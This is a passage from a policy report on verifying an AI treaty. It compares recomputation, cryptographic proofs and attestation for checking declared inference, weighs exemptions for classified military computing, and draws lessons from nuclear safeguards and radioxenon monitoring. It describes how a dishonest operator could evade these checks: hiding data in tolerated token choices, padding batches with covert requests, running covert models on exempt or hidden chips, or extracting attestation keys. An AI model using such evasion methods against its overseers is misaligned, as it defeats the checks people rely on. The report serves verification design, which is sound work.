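False alarms remain a problem when a test has to tolerate noise. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-alarm rate as 1 percent in the abstract and 0.01 percent in the text. If the lower figure applies to each token, a 600-token answer from an honest operator has about a 6 percent chance of containing a flagged token, and checking 3,200 such answers would flag about 190 of them. A verifier would therefore have to judge an operator by the total number of flagged tokens. Rinberg and colleagues calculate how much traffic to check to collect at least 1,000 bad messages. If 0.1 percent of messages were bad,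 that would take about a million checks instead of 3,200. However, they were looking for slight deviations, and a different model should be detectable from far fewer messages.

The check's tolerance also lets a dishonest operator hide information in ordinary answers by choosing among the words the check would accept. For a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues cut this leakage to less than 0.5 percent of what an unchecked operator could send. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

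That limit offers much less protection against smuggling out a covert model's answers, which take up far less space than its weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies the result to a data center with 200,000 chips and finds that about 40 megabits a second could still get out. At 16 bits per token, that is 2.5 million tokens a second, five times what the 10,000 agents in the earlier example would write. This worst-case estimate assumes that the data center runs at full load and the operator controls every answer.

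### Recomputing every bit

Cankaya's answer to this problem is to remove the tolerance. Using ordinary, unmodified inference software on rented NVIDIA chips, Cankaya found that repeated runs agreed to the last bit as long as the following stayed the same:

- the type of chip;
- the weights, in the number format that the operator used;
- the way the operator spread the model over several chips;
- the software versions;
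- the batch size at each step.

Most of the details to be logged rarely change, and the batch size adds only one number to the log for each step. Different chips of the same type gave identical results. The only real randomness came from a few routines for models stored as integers, in which the chip adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only model tested whose results could not be reproduced exactly, and Cankaya traced this to one of these routines.

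The verifier would not need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA chip. In one test on part of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the program's results matched the chip's in all 71 million values compared. Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 records a day would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many to imitate the rounding too.

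The program does not yet handle chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models. But mixture-of-experts models gave exactly the same results when rerun on real chips, so a verifier with matching hardware could check them now.

With exact recomputation, a record either matches or it doesn't, so one false record is enough to start an investigation. The figure of 3,200 checks is based on this assumption. Hardware faults would still cause some mismatches, but the operator could no longer blame rounding when a recorded word differs from the recomputed one.

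Exact results might also expose some undeclared work. If an operator adds covert requests to a batch of lawful ones, the larger batch can change how the chip rounds the lawful answers, so that they no longer match a recomputation at the declared batch size. In Cankaya's tests, only the number of requests in a batch affected the results, not their content.

This clue is unreliable. When the chips processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the results stopped depending on the batch size. When they generated text, neighboring batch sizes sometimes gave the same result. DeepSeek has also published software that makes results independent of batch size. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software that leaves such traces.

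### Cryptographic proofs

Recomputation requires the operator to bring its weights and its customers' messages to a shared cluster. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical certificate that a computation gave a certain result, would avoid that because anyone can check it without seeing the secret inputs. The verifier has to trust the mathematics but not a chip maker or the security of a building.

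The obstacle is the computing time needed to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares existing systems. One of these, zkLLM, takes about 13 minutes on an A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights read 2,048 tokens correctly, or about 0.4 seconds per token. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds.

Random sampling would make the proving workload manageable. At zkLLM's speed, proofs for 3,200 records of 6,000 tokens would take one A100 about 87 days, so around 90 chips could handle a daily sample for a model of that size. *Sable* (2026) reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per weight and token for a model with 32 billion weights, partly because it used a newer chip. But its proofs do not yet keep the weights secret, so an operator would have little reason to prefer them to recomputation on a guarded cluster.

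Most of these systems also prove the computation of a simplified copy of the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that they convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, while companies run it in floating-point arithmetic. On long texts, the two versions produce increasingly different results, so an honest operator might be unable to prove a true claim. Song's system proves a random sample of the steps in the computation that actually ran. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, one proof took 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

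Song's default settings would be too loose for a treaty. They guarantee detection only when at least half of the computation or half of the words in an answer are wrong. Song chose them to catch companies that save money by swapping in a cheaper model, which usually makes nearly all of the computation wrong. A state could let a covert model write 49 percent of every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would require 2,073 samples per proof instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much work.

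A valid proof also does not show which chips did the work. Song notes that faking the computation afterwards takes at least as much computation as doing it honestly, so a company trying to save money would have no reason to fake it. That might not deter a state, which could use hidden chips to do the declared work while the declared chips ran the covert model. Ordinary recomputation has the same weakness, although the rounding in Cankaya's method would at least reveal the type of chip.

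Other systems give up certainty for speed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that locks in a record of the whole computation and then proves only parts of it. For TinyLlama, a small open model, proving seven of 47 parts took 22 percent of the time needed to prove them all. Two of the seven were fixed, and the other five were chosen at random from the remaining 45. An operator who faked just one of those 45 would therefore have about an 11 percent chance of being caught. If the operator faked one in every answer, the verifier would need to check about 26 answers to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

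Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut the operator's proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The operator commits to all the model's internal values. The verifier picks one output value and recalculates it from the values in the previous layer, then picks one of those at random and repeats the process back to the input. In tests with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, no substantially different model passed.

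The guarantee covers only models whose answers differ substantially from the declared model's. It applies when an operator substitutes an unrelated covert model, but it is weaker when the operator uses a permitted model with a little extra training. The check suits a treaty because inspectors can repeat it many times, though the operator has to reveal some of the model's internal values.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a way to settle disputes between two computers that give different results. The computers compare their calculations at the midpoint, keep the half that contains the first disagreement, and repeat. A calculation with a trillion steps would need about 40 rounds, after which a referee recalculates a single step. A treaty could use a similar method when an operator disputes a failed check, if both sides' calculations are exactly repeatable. That would reduce the risk of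 a false accusation, though it could not show whether a faulty step was an accident.

### Attestation

With attestation, as in Confidential Computing, the chip identifies the model by signing a statement of what it loaded. This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, and Xia and colleagues describe it as fast. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, secret keys and protection against tampering.

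Song notes that this kind of attestation is not available on Amazon's Trainium chips or on Google's TPUs, which made up about a fifth of the world's stock in Epoch AI's count.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use attestation only for spot checks. Their system, AFTUNE, runs the model at normal speed on ordinary chips and records hashes of the values that pass between groups of layers. A customer can later pick one group, and a protected area on an ordinary processor recomputes it and reports whether the result matches the recorded hashes. The protected memory never has to hold the whole model, and the weights stay with the company running it.

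The table compares the methods.

| Method | Cost | Maturity | What the verifier must trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputation with tolerance | One reading pass per sampled record | Tests on open models with up to 30 billion weights | The log and the guarded cluster |
| Exact recomputation | The same on matching chips, much more in software | Software version tested on a model with 4 billion weights | The log, including batch sizes, and the guarded cluster |
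| Full cryptographic proof | Minutes for a long prompt, even with a modest model | Research systems | The mathematics and the log |
| Proof of random parts | Milliseconds to minutes | Early research, mostly on small models | The mathematics, the log, and enough checks to catch small fakes |
| Attestation | Low | In commercial use for customer privacy | The chip maker and the chip's resistance to tampering |

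*Beyond Training* rates attestation of inference as near-term, meaning two to three years of further work, but this assumes a cooperative operator. Jin and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the protected hardware out of their analysis, which is reasonable for a customer worried about a careless cloud company. But a state that owns the building can open the machines, and one extracted key might let it sign false statements about every model it runs. A treaty verifier would do better to supply and guard the machines that run the spot checks, which again requires a shared cluster.

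## Whether government and military computing can be included in the accounts

Recomputation and spot checks depend on the operator bringing its records to a guarded cluster. A tax authority might agree to that, but an air force planning an operation would not want its questions and answers near a rival's equipment.

Classified computing also lacks most of the outside evidence that inspectors can use to check a company's declaration. A company's customers can confirm what they ordered, and auditors can compare invoices with chip-hours. A classified cluster's customer is the government under inspection, and an engineer who described the work to a foreign inspector would usually be committing a crime.

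### How one exemption undoes the account

Suppose a state owns a million AI chips, and the verifier can account perfectly for 990,000 of them. The treaty exempts the other 10,000 because they do classified work. A state with a covert model would run it on the exempt chips, so accounting for the rest would not reveal it. At the benchmark speed, 900 H200s can run 10,000 agents, so the exempt chips could run more than 100,000.

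An exemption is worse than a measurement error of the same size. The verifier can reduce the error with better instruments, and an operator who hides covert use within it risks misjudging its size. But nobody checks an exempt cluster, so the state can run a covert model there at full speed for years.

An exemption could also spread beyond government work if it covered a kind of work rather than particular buildings, because an operator could then explain any missing chip-hours as a secret government job. In the earlier ledger for 100,000 chips, the operator could label the unexplained 3.6 million chip-hours "classified inference", and the accounts would balance. The risk is real because governments rent computing from the same companies that serve the public.

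### How much AI governments already use

The US military increasingly relies on commercial models. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In May 2026 it announced agreements to run systems from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services on its classified networks (Noury 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*).

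Oracle became the eighth company to sign a Pentagon agreement for classified AI deployment. Oracle says it operates 10 cloud regions dedicated to the US government and its customers (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Services in these regions extend to Top Secret work and to Special Access Programs, which restrict information even among people with security clearances.

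The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a general AI platform for its staff, which opened in December 2025. OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI* gives the Pentagon's own figures for the first five months: more than 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents. ChatGPT and Grok have since joined Google's Gemini on the platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

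Fifty million prompts would require little computing. At 6,000 tokens each, the average record length that Cankaya assumed, they would total 300 billion tokens. Over five months that is about 23,000 tokens a second, which 25 chips could handle at 1,000 tokens a second each. The agents may have used far more, and the figures leave out the classified networks.

Outsiders learn slowly about the military's arrangements with AI companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes military work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Company staff who maintain a model for the military might at least know that something had changed. But the military can run and modify open models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, without the developer's help.

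Even the owner of a classified network may struggle to control which models run on it. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Anthropic's Claude was among the few models available in classified settings, mostly through a Palantir platform. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpIndia reports that some of Anthropic's technology stayed on the networks because people depended on it, and that the National Security Agency was reportedly exploring the use of the company's Mythos model. If a treaty limited classified networks to approved models, inspectors would have to allow for delays in removing models before treating an unapproved one as cheating.

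Less is public about China. Reuters reported in October 2025, based on tenders, patents and research papers, that the Chinese military and its suppliers were adopting DeepSeek's models. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown an autonomous vehicle that used one of them. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the military could run its models without a contract and without the company having any record of it. None of this shows how many chips either country uses for classified work, which a verifier would need to know first.

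### What existing law leaves out

Lawmakers have generally exempted this kind of computing. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it also covers a company doing this work for a defense ministry.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the Act's introductory text, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must still meet its requirements. A treaty could apply the same rule to buildings, so that a data center serving both an army and the public would not be exempt.

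Article 3 of the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The treaty also lets states leave out activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law.

If a treaty on dangerous models copied these exclusions, it would exempt the most likely violators. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says that AI agreements, like nuclear ones, will probably need to restrict both governments and companies. It expects states to accept less costly verification for AI because they currently treat AI security as a lower priority, though that might change as the risks become more pressing.

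### Submarine fuel

The closest precedent comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which inspects nuclear programs. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept its safeguards, the accounts and inspections that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The treaty forbids these countries nuclear weapons, but not nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) therefore lets them take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, under four conditions:

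- The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that none will go into nuclear weapons while safeguards are off.
- Safeguards stop only while the material is in that activity, and resume as soon as it returns to peaceful use.
- The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
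- The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but only to matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

No country has completed such an arrangement, so nobody knows how well it works. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are in talks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report* (November 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) examines the case of Canada, which planned nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the plan.

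Australia wants eight submarines under AUKUS, its pact with Britain and the United States. *Agenda item 11* (2026), the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's statement to the IAEA's board, reports that the talks cover how inspectors would treat the new facilities and where they would draw the boundary for counting material. Meanwhile, inspectors have visited sites and collected environmental samples. The three governments say the final arrangement will let the IAEA confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear activity. If it does, Australia will keep its military secrets without creating a large gap in the accounts.

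Australia also has a strong reason to finish the arrangement. Its partners may transfer nuclear material and equipment only once it is in place, according to another statement from the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna. An AI treaty could set a similar condition and withhold new chips from a state until it had agreed on how the verifier would treat its classified clusters. That would have less effect on the United States or China, which already own many chips.

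Brazil is negotiating under its own agreement, which provides for "special procedures" instead of a suspension of safeguards, and it proposed such procedures in May 2022. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes offers of technical measures to protect classified information about the fuel. Brazil is also building a prototype submarine reactor on land. In September 2024, inspectors tested a way of checking the building against its declared design while protecting sensitive information. This is the most encouraging part of the precedent, because inspectors have done useful work at a military reactor site. But the talks began more than four years ago, and a treaty that had to start quickly could not wait that long.

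### Objections to the exemption

Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, regards paragraph 14 as a loophole. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025), he warns that inspectors would lose "continuity of knowledge", their unbroken record of where the material is. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (2026), he expects the three programs to involve several thousand kilograms of weapons-grade and low-enriched uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium roughly enough for one bomb.

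Britain, speaking also for Australia and the United States, replied to Chinese criticism in the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). It argued that the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty foresaw submarine reactors and that paragraph 14 keeps these reactors within the safeguards system.

China and the United States also disagree about who should settle the terms. On November 18, 2026, China's ambassador to the IAEA said that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States says the IAEA may negotiate the monitoring directly with South Korea, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. An AI treaty would raise the same question, probably more sharply. Rivals might suspect a technical body of leniency if it settled the terms privately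 with each state, but they would learn about the classified clusters if they took part.

Computing also fits paragraph 14 less well than fuel does. When fuel returns from a submarine, inspectors can measure how much uranium is left and compare it with what the reactor should have used. A chip that returns from a classified cluster is the same whatever it computed. Turning reactor uranium into a bomb also takes a long time, which gives inspectors a chance to notice, whereas an operator can load a covert model onto a chip in minutes.

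### Declaring only chips and total computation

The least intrusive remedy resembles the third condition of paragraph 14. The state would declare how many chips its classified clusters hold and how much computation they did, without describing the work. Much of the chip count could come from the register that tracks each chip from the factory, so inspectors might need to enter a secret building only to check that the chips were still there.

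Declaring the total computing used would add little to a count of the chips. The verifier already knows the most that a given number of chips can do, and only the operator knows how much of that capacity it used. A power meter outside the building could roughly check the declared total, but a low total would not rule out a covert model, because the operator could train or run one in place of some lawful work. The totals could also reveal sensitive information, since a sudden rise before a military operation would warn the state's rivals.

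This remedy would give the verifier only an upper limit on the size of covert use. It would still be worth having, because a treaty cannot limit the exempt chips until someone has counted them.

### Sealing classified clusters

A stricter treaty could treat each classified cluster as a sealed box and check only its size and connections. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes something similar for weapons such as drones, dividing their software into verification zones, which inspectors may examine, and quarantine zones, which stay secret. Inspectors assume a quarantine zone contains AI until somebody proves otherwise. To show that a human controls the decision to fire, the state lets inspectors examine the part that fires the weapon and shows them that it receives no instructions from a quarantine zone.

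A treaty could assume that every sealed cluster runs a forbidden model and limit what the model could affect. The verifier would then not need evidence from the state about what happens inside. Inspectors would check the number of chips and the cables leaving the building. Scher and colleagues suggest that power use, heat and network traffic at the perimeter would give further clues, and that automated monitoring could replace some visits. Nuclear inspectors already rely partly on automated monitoring, using more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world.

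The difficulty is that the military needs its AI to reach many people. Suppose 100,000 staff each receive a 600-token answer every minute. That is a million tokens a second, or 32 megabits a second at four bytes per token. The same connection could instead carry the full output of 20,000 covert agents, each writing 50 tokens a second. Inspectors could not tell the two apart, because the state would encrypt the traffic.

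A treaty could separate routine government computing from secret work. Offices that need AI for logistics and paperwork would use clusters that the verifier checks fully while the contents stay protected, and only the most secret work would go to sealed clusters with almost no outside connection. A sealed cluster could still be used to design weapons or find flaws in foreign software, since the results could leave on paper. Scher and Thiergart would also keep AI data centers off sensitive military sites, but that would not help with clusters whose work is itself secret.

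### Capping the exempt share

The IAEA's model agreement also contains an exemption that, unlike paragraph 14, is capped. A state may ask to exempt small amounts of nuclear material, up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the enriched uranium counted at less than its full weight. Separate limits apply to less dangerous material, such as 20 metric tons for thorium. The cap on plutonium and enriched uranium is far below what a bomb needs, so the exemption is safe even if a state abuses it.

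A cap on exempt chips would be equally safe only if it were below the size of a harmful deployment. The table shows what clusters of different sizes could do. The first calculation uses the H200 benchmark for DeepSeek-R1. The second assumes that each chip trains at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and compares the result with the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

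| Exempt chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of world stock, end of 2025 | Agents at 50 tokens a second | Time to train past the MIRI limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 1,100 | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 11,000 | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 110,000 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 1.1 million | 7 hours |

Even under a cap of 1,000 chips, a state could covertly run as many agents as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, if its model took no more computing power to run than DeepSeek-R1. It could also train a forbidden model on those chips within weeks. A cap low enough to prevent both would probably be too low for an army that wants to use AI daily. The estimate of 25 chips for GenAI.mil's prompts suggests that office work alone might fit under a low cap, but long-running agents could need many times that number.

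The cap would have to be a fixed number of chips, because a cap set as a percentage of all chips would rise as the industry grew. A cap of 0.5 percent would allow 100,000 chips if the total were 20 million, and 250,000 if it were 50 million. The parties would also have to lower the fixed number as software improves.

A cap on exempt chips might still reassure both sides. If the United States and China could each exempt at most 10,000 chips, each would know roughly how much the other could do in secret and could keep an equal reserve. Neither could secretly match the other's commercial AI industry. This would help with a treaty meant to prevent a race, but not with one meant to stop anyone from gaining a dangerous ability.

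### Automated checks that release only a pass or fail

The remaining remedy is to take the pass-or-fail checks proposed for protecting companies' secrets and run them inside the state's own facility. An approved program could check that every loaded model is on the whitelist, or rerun a sample of secret requests.

Such a check would release very little information. If the verifier received a separate verdict on each of 3,200 samples a day, it would learn at most 3,200 bits a day, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. A military would worry more about the equipment. Its security officers would suspect that a foreign-designed device contained a hidden transmitter, and the verifier would suspect that the military had altered the device after delivery. The two sides could build several copies together, pick one at random for use, and take the others apart to inspect them.

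Scher and Thiergart describe hardware that might be used to account for government and military computing. In a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor accompanies each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the chip may contact. If somebody opens the enclosure, the device destroys the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. State militaries would be the hardest opponents for such a device, because they could keep it in their own buildings and attack it for as long as they liked.

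The whitelist also requires someone to examine each model before approving it, and a military would not hand over a model trained on its own secrets. The approval tests could instead run inside protected hardware that releases only the result. But good tests are already hard to design for models that researchers can question freely, and here the testers would see none of the answers. Passing the tests also would not establish how a model will be used, since an intelligence agency could use an approved model for a forbidden break-in.

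The remedy is weakest when the result is a "fail". A company accused of breaking the rules can show its records and trace the fault, but a military would refuse, so the verifier could not tell a hardware fault from a covert model. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, so that the verifier would not have to prove what the state was hiding. The parties could also agree beforehand that a classified cluster that fails on two separately built devices must stay switched off until it passes. The state would then lose some computing time after a false alarm, but nobody would have to accuse it of cheating on evidence they could not show.

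## Whether declaring lawful activity has helped in nuclear verification

Nuclear inspectors have dealt for decades with lawful activity that can resemble or hide violations, often with help from the industries that carry it out. Plants that make isotopes for hospitals release the same radioactive gas as an underground nuclear test. Plants that separate plutonium for reactor fuel handle so much of it that an ordinary measurement error can exceed the amount needed for a bomb.

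### Medical isotopes and the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates, and some of its stations sample the air for radioactive xenon. Xenon reacts with almost nothing, so it can seep out of an underground test even when nearly everything else stays trapped, and the wind can carry it thousands of kilometers. The stations look for four forms, or isotopes, of xenon, with half-lives from nine hours to 12 days.

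Plants that make medical isotopes also release xenon. Hospitals use technetium-99m for imaging, and it comes from uranium that has spent about a week in a reactor. When chemists dissolve the uranium, some of the xenon escapes through the plant's chimney. Fuel in a power station stays in the reactor for more than a year, and its metal rods keep most of the xenon in. Hoffman and Berg (2018), in *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution*, explain that the short irradiation gives an isotope plant's xenon a mixture of isotopes similar to that of a nuclear explosion.

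Civilian facilities and nuclear tests also release overlapping amounts of radioxenon, measured in becquerels (Bq), or decays per second. *A Review of Global Radioxenon Background Research and Issues* (Bowyer, 2020) estimates that the average power station releases about 10⁹ Bq a day and an isotope plant 10⁹ to 10¹³. Underground tests have each released a total of anywhere from under 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ Bq. One of the largest isotope plants can therefore release 10,000 times as much in a day as a well-contained test releases in total.

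*STAX Project* (Auer, Hellman and Rizescu, 2021) reports that the major isotope plants emit about ten times as much radioactive xenon as all the world's nuclear power stations. Mika Nikkinen, an expert at the CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network, reported up to 400 detections a year at one station and only one at others. Miley (2021) notes that the network's designers planned it around the sensitivity of the instruments, without knowing the background levels.

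### How much sensitivity came back

The simplest remedy is to compare isotope ratios, which requires no cooperation from the plants. The network's data center treats a sample as suspicious if it contains more than five times as much xenon-135 as xenon-133, or more than twice as much xenon-133m as xenon-131m. *Applications in nuclear explosion monitoring using predictive source models for radioxenon discharges*, by Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues, reports that chimney measurements from isotope plants never exceeded the first threshold, although a few exceeded the second.

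But xenon-135 has a half-life of only nine hours. Three days after a release, about 0.4 percent of it remains, compared with two-thirds of the xenon-133, so the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 has fallen about 160-fold. A test that began with a ratio of 100 would then show a ratio of about 0.6, far below the threshold. Other isotopes may also be too faint to measure. Bowyer reports that stations usually cannot use the four-isotope comparison, which is the most powerful, and often cannot compare even three. Mixing with xenon from lawful sources distorts the ratios further and can cause both false alarms and missed tests.

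Screening by ratios also wrongly flags some lawful releases. Hoffman and Berg examined air samples from Ottawa after the nearby Chalk River site had stopped making medical isotopes but kept its research reactor running. Many samples still resembled those from an explosion. They concluded that screening by ratios alone would produce many false positives near such reactors, and that monitors would need information from the operators.

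A limit on emissions would reduce the problem at its source. Bowyer, Kephart and colleagues concluded in *Maximum Reasonable Radioxenon Releases from Medical Isotope Production Facilities* (2013) that a plant releasing no more than 5 × 10⁹ Bq a day would have little effect on the stations, and that large producers could meet this limit. The largest emitters would have to cut their releases about 2,000-fold, which would reduce their contribution at every station by the same factor.

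The limit is voluntary, and some plants are far above it. Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues, in *Creating time pattern models of radioxenon releases from nuclear facilities*, give average releases of 8 × 10¹⁰ and 1.4 × 10¹² Bq a day for two isotope plants, or 16 and about 270 times the limit. The lower figure is doubtful because the same data put that plant's 95th percentile at 2.5 × 10¹² Bq a day, so its ordinary average must be at least a twentieth of that, or about 1.3 × 10¹¹.

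Reducing emissions at one plant can also raise them elsewhere. According to Hoffman and Berg, the typical xenon level at many stations barely changed when Chalk River stopped production. Production seems to have moved to other plants, including one in Belgium whose emissions were about 10 percent higher during a month without Canadian production. The Canadian reactor also continued to release xenon.

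### Subtracting what the chimneys report

The remedy closest to an AI declaration is the Source Term Analysis of Xenon project, or STAX. It installs monitors in the chimneys of plants that volunteer and shares the readings with national data centers under agreements that control access. Metz, Friese and Bowyer, in *Successes in the Monitoring of Noble Gas Backgrounds at the Release Source*, list participating sites in Belgium, Australia, Argentina, Britain and the United States. A weather model calculates how much of each plant's xenon should have reached a station, and analysts subtract that amount:

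net signal = xenon measured at the station − xenon expected from the plants

Bowyer reports that in a first international exercise, this removed the effect of isotope plants to within 10 to 15 percent. If a plant added 20 millibecquerels per cubic meter (mBq/m³) to the air at a station, the uncertainty left after subtraction would be 2 or 3 mBq/m³, so analysts could look for a signal about a tenth the size of the lawful one. This is a large improvement, but much smaller than the 2,000-fold cut that the emission limit would bring at the largest plants.

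Results in regular use are more mixed. In *Use of STAX data in global-scale simulation of 133Xe atmospheric background*, Generoso, Achim and colleagues (2022) replaced their constant estimate for the Belgian plant with readings taken every 15 minutes. At two sites 250 and 400 kilometers away, the predicted concentration changed by more than a factor of two more than a third of the time, and by more than a factor of five about 10 percent of the time. The readings improved the timing of the predicted peaks near Paris, but some peaks were still the wrong size, mainly because of the weather data and the transport model. Beyond 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers, the readings made no detectable difference.

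Annual totals are a poor substitute for such readings, even when they are accurate. For one isotope plant that Kalinowski and colleagues studied, an estimate based on the yearly total was within about 11 percent of the measured average, but the plant released about eight times its average on its heaviest days. An inspector who saw a sudden peak at a station and knew only the yearly total could not tell whether the plant had caused it. For the same reason, a monthly total of chip-hours would help an AI verifier much less than a timestamped record of chip use.

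Knowing only where the lawful plants are can also help. Eslinger, Sarathi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Nuisance Background on Source Location*, simulated 384 small releases from explosions near a power station and an isotope plant that each emitted 10¹⁰ Bq a day. Their method used the locations of the two plants but had to estimate how much they released. The plants added 5 to 28 mBq/m³ to the highest samples, depending on the week. With 84 samplers, the method generally needed an explosion to add 1 to 5 mBq/m³ to at least one sample.

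Without the plants, 254 of the releases would have been detectable. Of these, 195 added at least 1 mBq/m³ to a sample and 114 added at least 5, so the method could probably still find between 45 and 77 percent of them. With only eight samplers, a release had to add about 5 mBq/m³ to be detected, and the estimates of its location became much less accurate. The real network is far sparser than either version, and the largest isotope plants emit up to 1,000 times as much as the simulated one.

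Subtracting the xenon released by isotope plants also depends on honest readings. A state could try to hide a test by overstating how much xenon its plant had released, and analysts would then subtract the test's xenon along with the plant's. STAX reduces this risk by supplying the monitors, but plants choose whether to join. Bowyer notes that some isotope plants are not well documented and that some important ones have never published their average emissions.

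Even so, the lawful background has not ruined the network. *Impact of Industrial Nuclear Emissions on Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miley and Eslinger, 2023) looked for readings that were unusual for each station. It found that the network could cover more of the world than negotiators had estimated in 1995, even for much smaller releases. The global result is encouraging because the analysis included the background and used a conservative method, although the background has a large effect in some regions and destroys most of the value of some stations. This approach also requires a record of each station's normal readings.

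### Plutonium unaccounted for

Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. The IAEA checks them by comparing what should be in the plant with what is there, and the difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and finds 560 at the end. It should have 600, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kilograms. Somebody might have taken the missing plutonium, or it might be stuck in pipes, or the scales might be slightly wrong.

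The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The 1 percent figure is an assumption, not an IAEA standard. A news brief, OODA Loop's *Japan 'loses' 206kg of plutonium*, gives 1 percent or less as the normal margin for measuring liquid plutonium. The conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. At 0.3 percent, the error would be 24 kilograms, or three significant quantities, and it would fall to one only at 0.1 percent.

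Detecting a theft is harder than the ratio of ten suggests. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, and inspectors raise an alarm only when MUF exceeds 132 kilograms, so that an honest plant sets off an alarm in 5 percent of years. Stealing 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm only to about 6 percent. A thief would have to take about 260 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure, before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of noticing.

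At least one real plant has reported a shortfall about three times the 1 percent in the example. A Japanese plant at Tokaimura extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium after it opened in 1977, which was 206 kilograms, or about 3 percent, less than expected, according to Dawn. An official blamed mostly measurement problems and miscalculations.

Sellafield in Britain could not account for nearly 66 pounds (30 kilograms) of plutonium. The authorities said that this was within international standards and that there was no evidence of a real loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. BNFL, which ran the plant, said that some years showed gains and others losses, as edie, a British environmental news site, reported. The gains support measurement error as an explanation, since theft can't cause them, but they don't rule out a theft hidden within a year's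 error. Repeated shortfalls, as at Tokaimura, deserve more suspicion.

### What inspectors added

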